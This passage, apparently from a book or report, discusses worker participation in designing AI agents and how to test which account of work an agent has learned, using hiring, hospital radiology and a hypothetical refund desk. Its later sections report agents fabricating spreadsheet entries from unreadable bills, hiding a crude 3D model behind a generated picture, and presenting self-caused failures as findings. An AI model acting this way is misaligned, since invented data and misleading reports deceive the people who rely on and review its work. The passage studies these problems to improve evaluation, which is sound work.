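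The researchers also believed they had a duty to support the weaker side. A consultant paid by management to run a workshop has no such duty, and the workers may have no union to protect them if they object. A company that copies the mock-ups without these conditions may learn a lot about the work, but it should not expect workers to tell it the project is a bad idea.

### How a hiring system kept its experts

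Developers sometimes hope to do without experts by training systems on data. In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman describe a European multinational they call MultiCo, which received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions. Its human resources (HR) team worried that managers' biases affected whom they hired, and it bought a system that compared applicants with the company's best employees.

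To build the new system, the HR team asked more than 350 current candidates and 40 top performers to play short computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness. The results showed that assessors tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as proof of bias. But they had picked the top performers by appraisal scores, so the system still depended on managers' opinions, which now entered at an earlier stage.

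The system went live in 2018 as part of a process with four steps:

1. Applicants played the games, and the algorithm gave each a percentage for how well they matched the top performers. HR staff used this score to decide who went on.
2. Applicants recorded video answers. HR staff rated these themselves on a standard form, because they did not yet trust the algorithm's video ratings.
3. Applicants visited the company for role-plays and an interview, and junior managers rated their social skills.
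4. Senior managers watched the remaining applicants in a group and decided whom to hire.

HR staff had set a score below which they would reject applicants, but they soon began to make exceptions. Managers overruled the algorithm's assessments. Some applicants complained, and others tried to game the system. The company's data scientists blamed users for using the algorithm incorrectly. Van den Broek and colleagues, who called their findings preliminary, observed that the groups had different ideas of fairness. For example, the data scientists wanted everyone to apply the score consistently, while applicants wanted a proper chance to show what they could do.

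The same three researchers also report a two-year study of developers who set out to build a hiring system without relying on hiring experts. The developers went back and forth between leaving out the experts' knowledge and bringing it in. As the developers and experts worked with the system, both groups began to question how they knew who was a good candidate. In the end, they combined machine learning with the experts' judgment.

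These experts returned because the developers needed them, which is the first of the three reasons for participation. They had no right to take part, and a better algorithm might have removed the need for them. If the developers at MultiCo had followed the third reason, they would also have asked what part applicants and recently hired trainees should have in the design.

### Workers and an agent's written rules

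Workers can now change part of an agent directly because many of its instructions are ordinary text. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that handles the emails needed to bring speakers to an event. Two organizers who used it in their own work could edit its rules and message templates and test them on simulated replies from the people they planned to invite. The edited rules worked well in predictable situations, but real replies brought surprises, and the organizers had to keep adjusting the rules and the tone. One went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex."

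Each organizer was editing rules for their own work. Giving workers a part in the design is harder when an agent learns from one person and serves many. The participants in the experiment by Song and colleagues changed little in their draft skills. Reviewers might find more mistakes if they tried the skill on a case they remember as difficult instead of reading a tidy summary of what they had just said.

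When people disagree about a rule, they need to work it out as a group. For *PolicyPad* (2025), Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed 19 online workshops that OpenAI held in early 2024 with nine experts in clinical mental health. The experts sorted examples of users' questions, then drafted rules for how the model should answer, merged similar rules and voted. They often wanted to see immediately what a proposed rule would do, so Feng and colleagues built software in which a group writes rules in a shared document while each member privately tests how the model responds to them.

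Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tried it in eight groups. It led to more rules not found in existing policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, than a simpler tool did. Some of the new rules said more precisely when a model should refer someone to a human expert, or what it should ask before giving advice. Novelty is a limited measure, though, because a new rule may never reach a model. The experts had at least two years' experience with clients and either held or were studying for an advanced degree, so the drafts reflect qualified professionals' account more than their clients'.

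The hospital could use the same method. Nurses and bed managers would each write a discharge rule, apply both rules to twenty past cases and discuss only the cases where the results differed. This would probably be more useful than arguing about whether 11 a.m. is reasonable in general.

One meeting with workers is rarely enough, because a group's conventions keep developing. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes machine maintenance specialists who interpret an AI system's output together and refine its rules.

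*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes how workers took part in designing a system that trains new call-takers at an American emergency call center. Call-takers, trainees, quality reviewers and managers met the developers every week to report faults and discuss which features should come first. Users could also send reports during a training session, and the developers used these reports to handle unusual situations that nobody had foreseen.

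A shorter process can still change a tool. For *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), researchers held two 90-minute workshops with staff of two social service agencies. The staff complained about manual paperwork, and the resulting tool could turn their rough notes into the agencies' standard formats. The researchers then studied how staff used it. But they had planned from the start to design a generative AI tool, so the staff had more influence over its features than over whether to have one.

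### Data that workers collect

Workers who dispute an employer's records often have only their memories as evidence, but some have started to collect their own data. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organization, analyzed 12,000 rides by 55 drivers in California and found that the drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. According to *FairFare* (2025), this was far less than a 2020 state ballot measure had promised, and the study helped bring about laws protecting drivers in other states. *FairFare* presents a tool that helps labor organizers pool and analyze such data.

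*FareShare* (2025) describes another tool, which estimates the wages drivers lose when a company locks them out of its app. Two lead organizers and a lawyer from a drivers' organization informed the design by explaining how they handled appeals and what they counted as success. The tool helps drivers challenge what the company's algorithm did, but it gives them no control over the algorithm.

Nurses could similarly record why they delayed each discharge, in their own words and in a file that managers could not edit. The agent would then have a second source, and the nurses could check the agent's decisions against the file. The nurses would need to protect patients' privacy, and someone would have to keep the file.

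That burden can divide workers from the people who speak for them. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Health Care Work* (2025) tried out data collection with 11 home care workers and 15 advocates. The advocates cared more about long-term collective gains, and they may have been right about what would help most, but the workers had to fill in the forms after their shifts and wanted some immediate benefit in return.

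### Criticisms of participation

Critics most often object that organizations ask people for their views without giving them any power. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing," in which a company uses consultation to make a system look legitimate. Fernando Delgado and colleagues found in 2023 that most participatory AI projects consulted people and few let them make the important decisions. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) similarly found that, of 96 publications reviewed, 25 used experts to label data or recorded data about them, and only two involved an expert in deciding what a system should do or how it should perform.

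Even well-meaning organizers keep a good deal of control. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with people who bring participants into machine-learning projects. These organizers usually decided which categories the data would have and what participants would learn about the technology. Showing a prototype at the first meeting could make it harder for anyone to propose doing without machine learning.

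Even limited choices can matter to the people who live with them. In a factory project in *Participatory AI* (2025), researchers chose the technical methods, but workers rejected augmented-reality glasses and got a table display instead. In Wikinsert, another project in the paper, discussions with users led the designers to drop automation. Some participants in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* influenced whether a system was ready for use. Consultation can therefore lead to real power, though organizers usually decide how much.

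Participation can also be a way for a company to get workers' knowledge without paying for it. *Dynamics of Data Work in AI Implementation Processes*, based on a manufacturing and an administrative case in Germany, found that introducing AI creates extra data work that a company cannot outsource, because it depends on knowledge of the organization. If staff do this work on top of their normal jobs, they are building part of the agent on their own time.

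Agents make this objection stronger than it was in the 1980s. UTOPIA's researchers watched a typographer work at a mock-up to design a better tool for her. A company could record the same session today and train an agent to do the layout. Paying workers for their hours in meetings is a partial answer, since the company may use what it learned from them for years afterward. Workers need to agree with the company beforehand on what it may do with the material and whether they can withdraw it.

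Participants may also differ from their colleagues. In a project with Danish labor inspectors that followed UTOPIA, a small group that many colleagues already thought of as strong got computers, trips to workshops and attention from management. The inspectors also took over filing that a few secretaries had done, and the secretaries thought the inspectors did it less carefully. Workers can reduce this problem by electing their representatives and replacing some of them during the project, but an elected group of nurses will still include no patients.

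Better representation reveals more of the conflicts. Bjerknes and Bratteteig quote Grønbæk, another researcher in their tradition, who accepted that trying out prototypes could uncover conflicts but not resolve them. An earlier Swedish project, DEMOS, proposed resolving them by having unions and managers negotiate over new computer systems as they do over pay. This works for conflicts between workers and managers, but it doesn't help the typist whose union colleagues want her tasks.

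The last objection is that participation takes time and money. In the factory project, the researchers had trouble getting workers' time because the company was short of staff. *Participatory AI* argues that early participation saves money later, as when Wikinsert avoided building features that nobody wanted. This is plausible, but the factory project had no long-term evaluation. A company that needs an agent by next month will not be persuaded by savings it may never be able to measure. It could start with a small part of the work and use the workers' experience to decide whether to extend it.

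### Telling influence from approval

A list of meetings and a signed approval form show only that workers were present. Bratteteig and Wagner (2014), in *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD*, offer a better basis for judging their influence. They divide design into creating choices, selecting among them, making the selected choice concrete, and evaluating the result. Workers may take part in one of these and have no say in the others. For the hospital's discharge agent, the difference might look like this:

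| Part of the design | Mere approval | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Creating choices | Nurses comment on one finished draft | Nurses can add options, including having no agent |
| Selecting | A manager hears their views and decides without giving reasons | Nurses share the decision, or can appeal against it |
| Making it concrete | A developer writes the instructions alone | Nurses try the instructions on real cases before the agent uses them |
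| Evaluating | Managers count the beds that became free | Nurses help choose the measures, and can have the agent paused |

The hospital can also keep evidence of whether the meetings change what the agent does. It should save the agent's planned instructions before the first meeting, then record each proposal, who made it, who decided on it and why. Afterwards, someone can run the old and new versions on the same past cases. If both send every patient home at the same hour, the meetings changed only the wording of the instructions.

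A difference between the versions doesn't prove that the nurses had influence either, since the developers might have made the same change without them. The most convincing evidence is a plan that managers or developers changed because the nurses objected. If there is no such change, everyone may have agreed from the start. An outsider could ask the nurses privately what they think would have happened if they had said no.

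Their influence also has to last through the next update. A developer who regenerates the agent's skill from the official procedure could erase the 2 p.m. exception for patients who live alone, and the nurses might find out only when a patient goes home to an empty apartment.

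## Testing which account the agent has absorbed, and correcting it

Testing the agent after each update could catch a lost exception before it harms a patient, but only if the answer key (the decisions testers treat as correct) includes that exception. The test's usefulness therefore depends heavily on who supplies the key, as a hypothetical refund desk illustrates.

The desk belongs to a company that sells evening classes. Customers have 30 days to ask for their money back, and the example covers 200 requests that arrived later than that. There are three accounts of how the desk handles them:

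- According to the manual, clerks refuse every late request.
- According to the records, clerks refunded 120 of the requests and refused 80. The form has no code for hardship, so they entered all 120 refunds as billing errors.
- According to the clerks, they refund late customers who were ill or had lost a relative. By that rule, 140 of the 200 requests qualify.

The clerks did not always follow their own rule. They refunded 110 of the 140 customers who qualified and refused the other 30, perhaps because some customers had no proof or some clerks were stricter. The remaining 10 refunds went to customers who had other reasons.

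| Requests | Number | Manual | Records | Clerks' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or bereavement, refunded | 110 | Refuse | Refund | Refund |
| Illness or bereavement, refused | 30 | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Other reason, refunded | 10 | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |
| Other reason, refused | 50 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose a developer builds three agents, each following one account perfectly, and scores them all against three answer keys, one per account. An agent's score on another account's key is the share of requests on which the two accounts agree. The manual and the records agree only on the 80 refusals, or 40% of the requests. The manual and the clerks' rule agree on the 60 requests that do not qualify, or 30%. The records and the clerks' rule agree on 110 refunds and 50 refusals, or 80%.

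| Agent follows | Score with manual as key | Score with records as key | Score with clerks' rule as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| Records | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Clerks' rule | 30% | 80% | 100% |

Each agent gets a perfect score on its own key. Developers can easily test an agent on its own key by accident, because they often train a system on part of a data set and test it on the rest. If the agent and the key were both built from the records, the developer could truthfully report a score of 100%.

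Despite the fairly high 80% agreement in the table, one agent would refund 30 sick or bereaved customers whom the other would refuse. A small test could easily miss this, because only about four requests in a random sample of 20 would distinguish the records from the clerks' rule. Testing an agent on the 50 requests that everyone would refuse wouldn't show which account it learned.

The agent that follows the records has also learned a false reason, which does not show up in any of the scores. It would tell a bereaved customer that the company had made a mistake on her bill. If a developer later connected it to the billing software so it could confirm such mistakes, it would find none and might start refusing the customers the clerks used to help.

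Suppose a collective agreement reserves decisions on refunds of up to $50 for the clerks. Ninety of the 200 requests are for $50 or less, and all three agents decide these themselves, so each breaks the agreement 90 times. Checking the agents' decisions against any of the keys doesn't reveal these breaches, because the keys show only whether the customer should get the money, not who should decide.

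An agent that kept to the agreement would even lose marks under the keys. If it passed the 90 small requests to clerks and the testers marked those as wrong, it could score at most 55%, even if it handled the other 110 perfectly. If the testers added "pass to a clerk" as a possible answer, that agent could score 100%, and the other three could score at most 55%.

The company should not average these scores, because the records are evidence of what clerks did, the manual and the clerks' rule are claims about what clerks should do, and the agreement determines who may decide.

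### Hospital tools that did well on their developers' keys

Developers often call an answer key "ground truth," though it may be somebody's opinion. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) explains that the term generally means information that objective evidence has shown to be true, but in AI it means the data developers use to teach and check an algorithm.

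For an earlier study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 observing how managers in a large American hospital's radiology department evaluated five AI tools. Most of the managers were also practicing radiologists.

The developers reported each tool's accuracy mainly on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a perfect match with the key. A tool that estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand x-ray scored 0.989. One that looked for cancer in mammograms scored 0.93, which was 0.11 better than radiologists. At first the managers checked these keys mainly by asking who had written them, and trusted experienced specialists more than novices.

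Then they tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. One manager called the brain tumor tool's work "atrocious" because it had marked half the scalp as tumor and missed important parts of the tumor itself.

To find an explanation, the managers asked how the experts had produced the labels. For the mammogram tool, they found that radiologists had looked only at the current image, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. Radiologists normally compare an image with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession considers not doing so malpractice. The breast ultrasound tool similarly used two cropped images and left out clinical facts that a radiologist would consider.

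Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between know-what, the diagnosis an expert writes down, and know-how, the practices used to reach it when the evidence is uncertain. The keys contained only the written diagnosis. For the mammogram tool, however, the developers' published key came from biopsies, so the missing images probably matter most for the claim that the tool beat radiologists, because the radiologists had competed without images they would normally use.

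The hospital's own labels were not much better. For the brain tumor tool, one senior specialist had outlined the tumors. When the managers viewed one of these outlines, they could not agree on where the edges should be, and the field had several standards that gave different answers. Another manager admitted having no idea how consistently the department's experts judged bone age. Some of the disappointing results may therefore have come from the hospital's labels instead of the tools.

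The managers decided by considering the consequences of a mistake. They went ahead with a tool that moved urgent chest x-rays up the queue because radiologists would still read every image. They also kept exploring the bone age and brain tumor tools because their existing methods were poor. The future of the two breast cancer tools remained unclear because the managers could not tell whether the benefits justified the risks.

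The study covers one hospital and describes the trials mostly through the managers' reactions, so it cannot show how far the tools fell short. The tools were also much narrower than today's agents, which could open the patient's earlier images themselves. But if radiologists had written the answer key without those images, an agent could lose points for noticing something they had missed.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend leaving the final decision to human experts where knowledge is very uncertain. Elsewhere, they recommend training and testing tools on measures closer to how experts actually work. For the refund desk, this would mean asking clerks to judge each request with the customer's letter in front of them, since a list of amounts and codes would leave out information they normally consider.

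### Comparing how people and agents work

An agent can also reach the right answer while skipping required checks, as some did when assessing businesses in the tests of written procedures. Testers can look for this by comparing an agent's steps with those of people who do the same task.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* for 16 tasks, including checking attendance data, analyzing share prices and designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and had four agents do every task, which gave 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. Software saved the freelancers' clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Even after the researchers merged repetitive actions, the average human recording contained 981 actions, compared with 34 for an agent.

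To compare recordings that differed so much, they used a method with four steps:

1. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example when someone switched from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model joined neighboring pieces that belonged together and named the goal of each resulting step, such as formatting a data sheet.
3. The model paired the person's steps with the agent's, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.
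4. The researchers calculated what share of all the steps had a partner and how many of the paired steps came in the same order.

People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the shared steps were in the same order. Freelancers who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another. By this measure, an agent's work resembled a person's almost as closely as another person's did.

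The results of the work were much less similar. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Their methods also differed when the researchers looked at smaller steps. Agents used programs 93.8% of the time, even for slides and logos, while people often used ordinary software such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents' steps matched 34.9% of the smaller steps taken by people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of those taken by people who did not.

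A more serious problem is that the names given to an agent's steps can hide fabrication. One agent could not read the amounts on a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that the step names their software generated often just repeated the user's instruction. A step in which an agent invented five entries could therefore be named as if the agent had extracted the data from five receipts. A tester comparing the names would conclude that the agent had done what a person would do.

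The study's checks on its own method probably would not catch this. The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge whether the steps' names fitted the recorded actions, but the same model had named the steps. They also checked its judgments by hand and found substantial agreement. The average scores were high, but the method could still fail in the few cases where an agent hides something.

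The tests of success were also limited because they relied on programs that checked the work at several points, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs may not recognize every correct way to do a task. The freelancers did not belong to a single organization, so the comparison could show how people generally build a spreadsheet but not whether an agent had learned a particular company's customs.

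For the refund desk, a tester could compare an agent's trace with the traces of several clerks, then check details that the step names might hide. If a clerk reads the customer's letter before deciding, the tester should confirm that the agent opened the letter and that the agent's stated reason appears in it.

Companies may be tempted to use agents before anyone has done such checks. On the tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with estimated costs of $0.94 and $2.39 for two of the agents.

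### What newer agents do

The agents in that comparison ran on older models, and newer agents can complete more work to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's in 15.8% of projects. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 2.5%.

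Agents still sometimes hide poor work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and provide realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model of the room was crude. A reviewer had to open the 3D model to discover this.

An AI reviewer may be unable to judge an agent's work as people would. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as human reviewers did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a reviewer can help compare agents but can't determine whether one is good enough to use.

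Epoch AI, a research organization, tested agents on its own regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged them by the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

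Hong and colleagues point out that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these tasks if an employee had submitted them. They had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

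Stricter scoring makes the same kind of shortfall easier to see. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested agents on 70 requests about spreadsheets and counted an attempt as successful only if it met every criterion that professionals had written for the request. The best of 20 model configurations succeeded in 38.3% of attempts. When a request called for a list, some criteria required the agent to find every item and add nothing extra. The refund desk could use a similar rule, under which a correct refund with a false reason would fail.

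Showing reviewers an agent's steps helps them catch some errors but not others. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that people who saw a diagram of an agent's workflow understood the process better. But in one task the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real location in Europe, and the diagram did little to help reviewers spot this because they had to question the place name itself. Similarly, a clerk who knows that the form has no hardship code would question "billing error," while an outside reviewer might see a tidy process and approve it.

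### Tracing and removing what the agent learned

If a test shows that the refund agent has learned the false reason, how hard it is to remove depends on what the company has done with the records since the clerks filled them in. Ekelhart and colleagues distinguish four ways a worker's contribution can be transformed, and a mistake can spread through a system in the same ways.

| Transformation | Example at the refund desk | What the company needs to undo it |
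|---|---|---|
| Replicative: software copies the original | The 120 refund records go into the agent's search index | A list of all the copies |
| Derivative: software interprets or condenses it | A model writes a skill that allows late refunds for billing errors | A link from the skill to the records behind it |
| Parametric: training absorbs it into a model | A developer fine-tunes the agent on the records | The training data, and usually another round of training |
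| Propagative: another system takes over the result | The agent's decisions become training examples for its successor | A record of every later system |

Copies are the easiest to deal with because each one still looks like the original. The company can find the 120 records by their code and correct them. But the software may also have split the records into smaller pieces or kept temporary copies, and an agent could keep using a copy that nobody remembered.

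A derivative is harder to trace because it may combine several sources. The rule about billing errors might come from the 120 refund records, a paragraph in the manual about genuine mistakes and the model's own guess. Deleting the rule would remove the false reason, but it might also remove the correct instructions for genuine mistakes. To remove only the false reason, the company would have to know where each part of the rule came from.

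A fine-tuned model has no separate rule for developers to delete. They can train the model again without the faulty records, but this is expensive and requires them to have kept a clean set of data. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something are approximate, can damage its other abilities and are hard to verify. If the training went into an adapter, a detachable add-on to the main model, developers can delete the whole adapter, but they would lose everything the clerks contributed to it, including what was correct.

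A successor may have learned from the agent's decisions without using the original records, so correcting those records would not change it. Rules about the original material may not help either. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes its logs after 90 days but trains a model on them in the second week.

Their main proposal is to record provenance as each step happens, when it is easiest to do. A record would list who contributed an item, where the system stores it, its source and purpose, how confidential it is, what the system did to it and what later systems use it. For the refund skill, a developer could use such a record to trace the rule about billing errors back to the clerks' forms.

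Provenance records show where information came from but not whether it is true, so the developer would still have to ask a clerk why so many late requests had the same code. The records would also identify the clerks who gave refunds against the manual, and a manager could use this to discipline them. Before collecting such data, the company should agree with the clerks or their union on who may see names and for what purpose.

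Ekelhart and colleagues also want systems to keep contributions separable, so that a worker could take general methods to a new job while the employer kept its confidential information. An agent's memory could store a lesson, such as accepting a hospital letter as proof of illness, apart from the case it came from. This would also help with corrections, because the company could remove a customer's details and keep the lesson. No one yet knows whether software can separate the two reliably, since a single sentence may contain both a useful rule and a customer's name.

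Their last proposal is a procedure for when a worker leaves. The company would first use the provenance records to list everything she contributed. It would then export, edit or delete each item as she and the company had agreed, and record anything it could not remove from a model. Finally, someone would check the exported material against the list and scan it for confidential information.

These are design proposals, and Ekelhart and colleagues report no trial of the complete system. They say current platforms contain only parts of it and the rest is possible with known techniques, though much harder to add later. The proposals leave open who should own or control a contribution, and European law gives workers limited help. The right to data portability covers personal data that someone provided, not what a system inferred from it, and the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk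 systems as a whole, not to each person's contribution. Workers who want more would have to get it in a contract or collective agreement.

A company that cannot trace a mistake may still be able to correct the agent's behavior with a written instruction. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how a person had processed the scanned bills, the agent viewed them one at a time and completed the task correctly. In another task, a similar description did not help an agent that was stuck trying to find its files. An instruction also doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the old behavior could return if somebody shortens or rewrites the instruction.

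The refund desk also needs to add a code for hardship to its form. Otherwise, clerks will keep recording hardship refunds as billing errors, and the next agent will learn the same false reason from the new records.

### A test plan

For the refund desk, a useful test could fit into four steps:

1. Choose cases on which the accounts conflict. The testers could take all 10 refunds given for other reasons and 20 requests from each of the two larger groups on which the accounts differ. They should include amounts on both sides of $50, and write a few new cases for situations missing from the records, such as a request for exactly $50. A few requests that every account would refuse can show whether the agent has become too generous.
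2. Write a separate key for each account. Each key should include the decision, the reason and any checks the agent must make before deciding. The agreement needs its own key, with "pass to a clerk" as an answer. The testers should report each score separately, along with the cases behind it.
3. Ask people from each group to review the cases. Clerks, managers, a union representative and someone who can speak for customers should decide independently before they see the agent's answer. They need the documents they would normally use. If they disagree, the testers should keep all the answers and send the disagreement to whoever has authority to settle it.
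4. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the agent's skills, the manual, the form or the agreement. The developers should not see some of the cases, or they may adjust the agent until it passes those cases without correcting what it learned.

The people who choose the tasks also influence what a test can find. *JobBench* (2026) built its 130 tasks from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Other tests use tasks chosen mainly for their economic value. But letting workers choose the tasks does not guarantee that the answer keys contain their account of good work. Clerks at the refund desk might want to hand over late requests but still object to an answer key taken from the manual.

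The repeated tests will also need new cases that people have judged without the agent's help. Once the agent is working, many of the desk's records will be its own decisions, so it may appear more accurate only because the records increasingly agree with it. Lebovitz and colleagues cite a study of sales staff who kept relying on their own judgment after their company introduced a predictive tool, and used the tool only for show. This still produced data that trained the model further and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off all of them.
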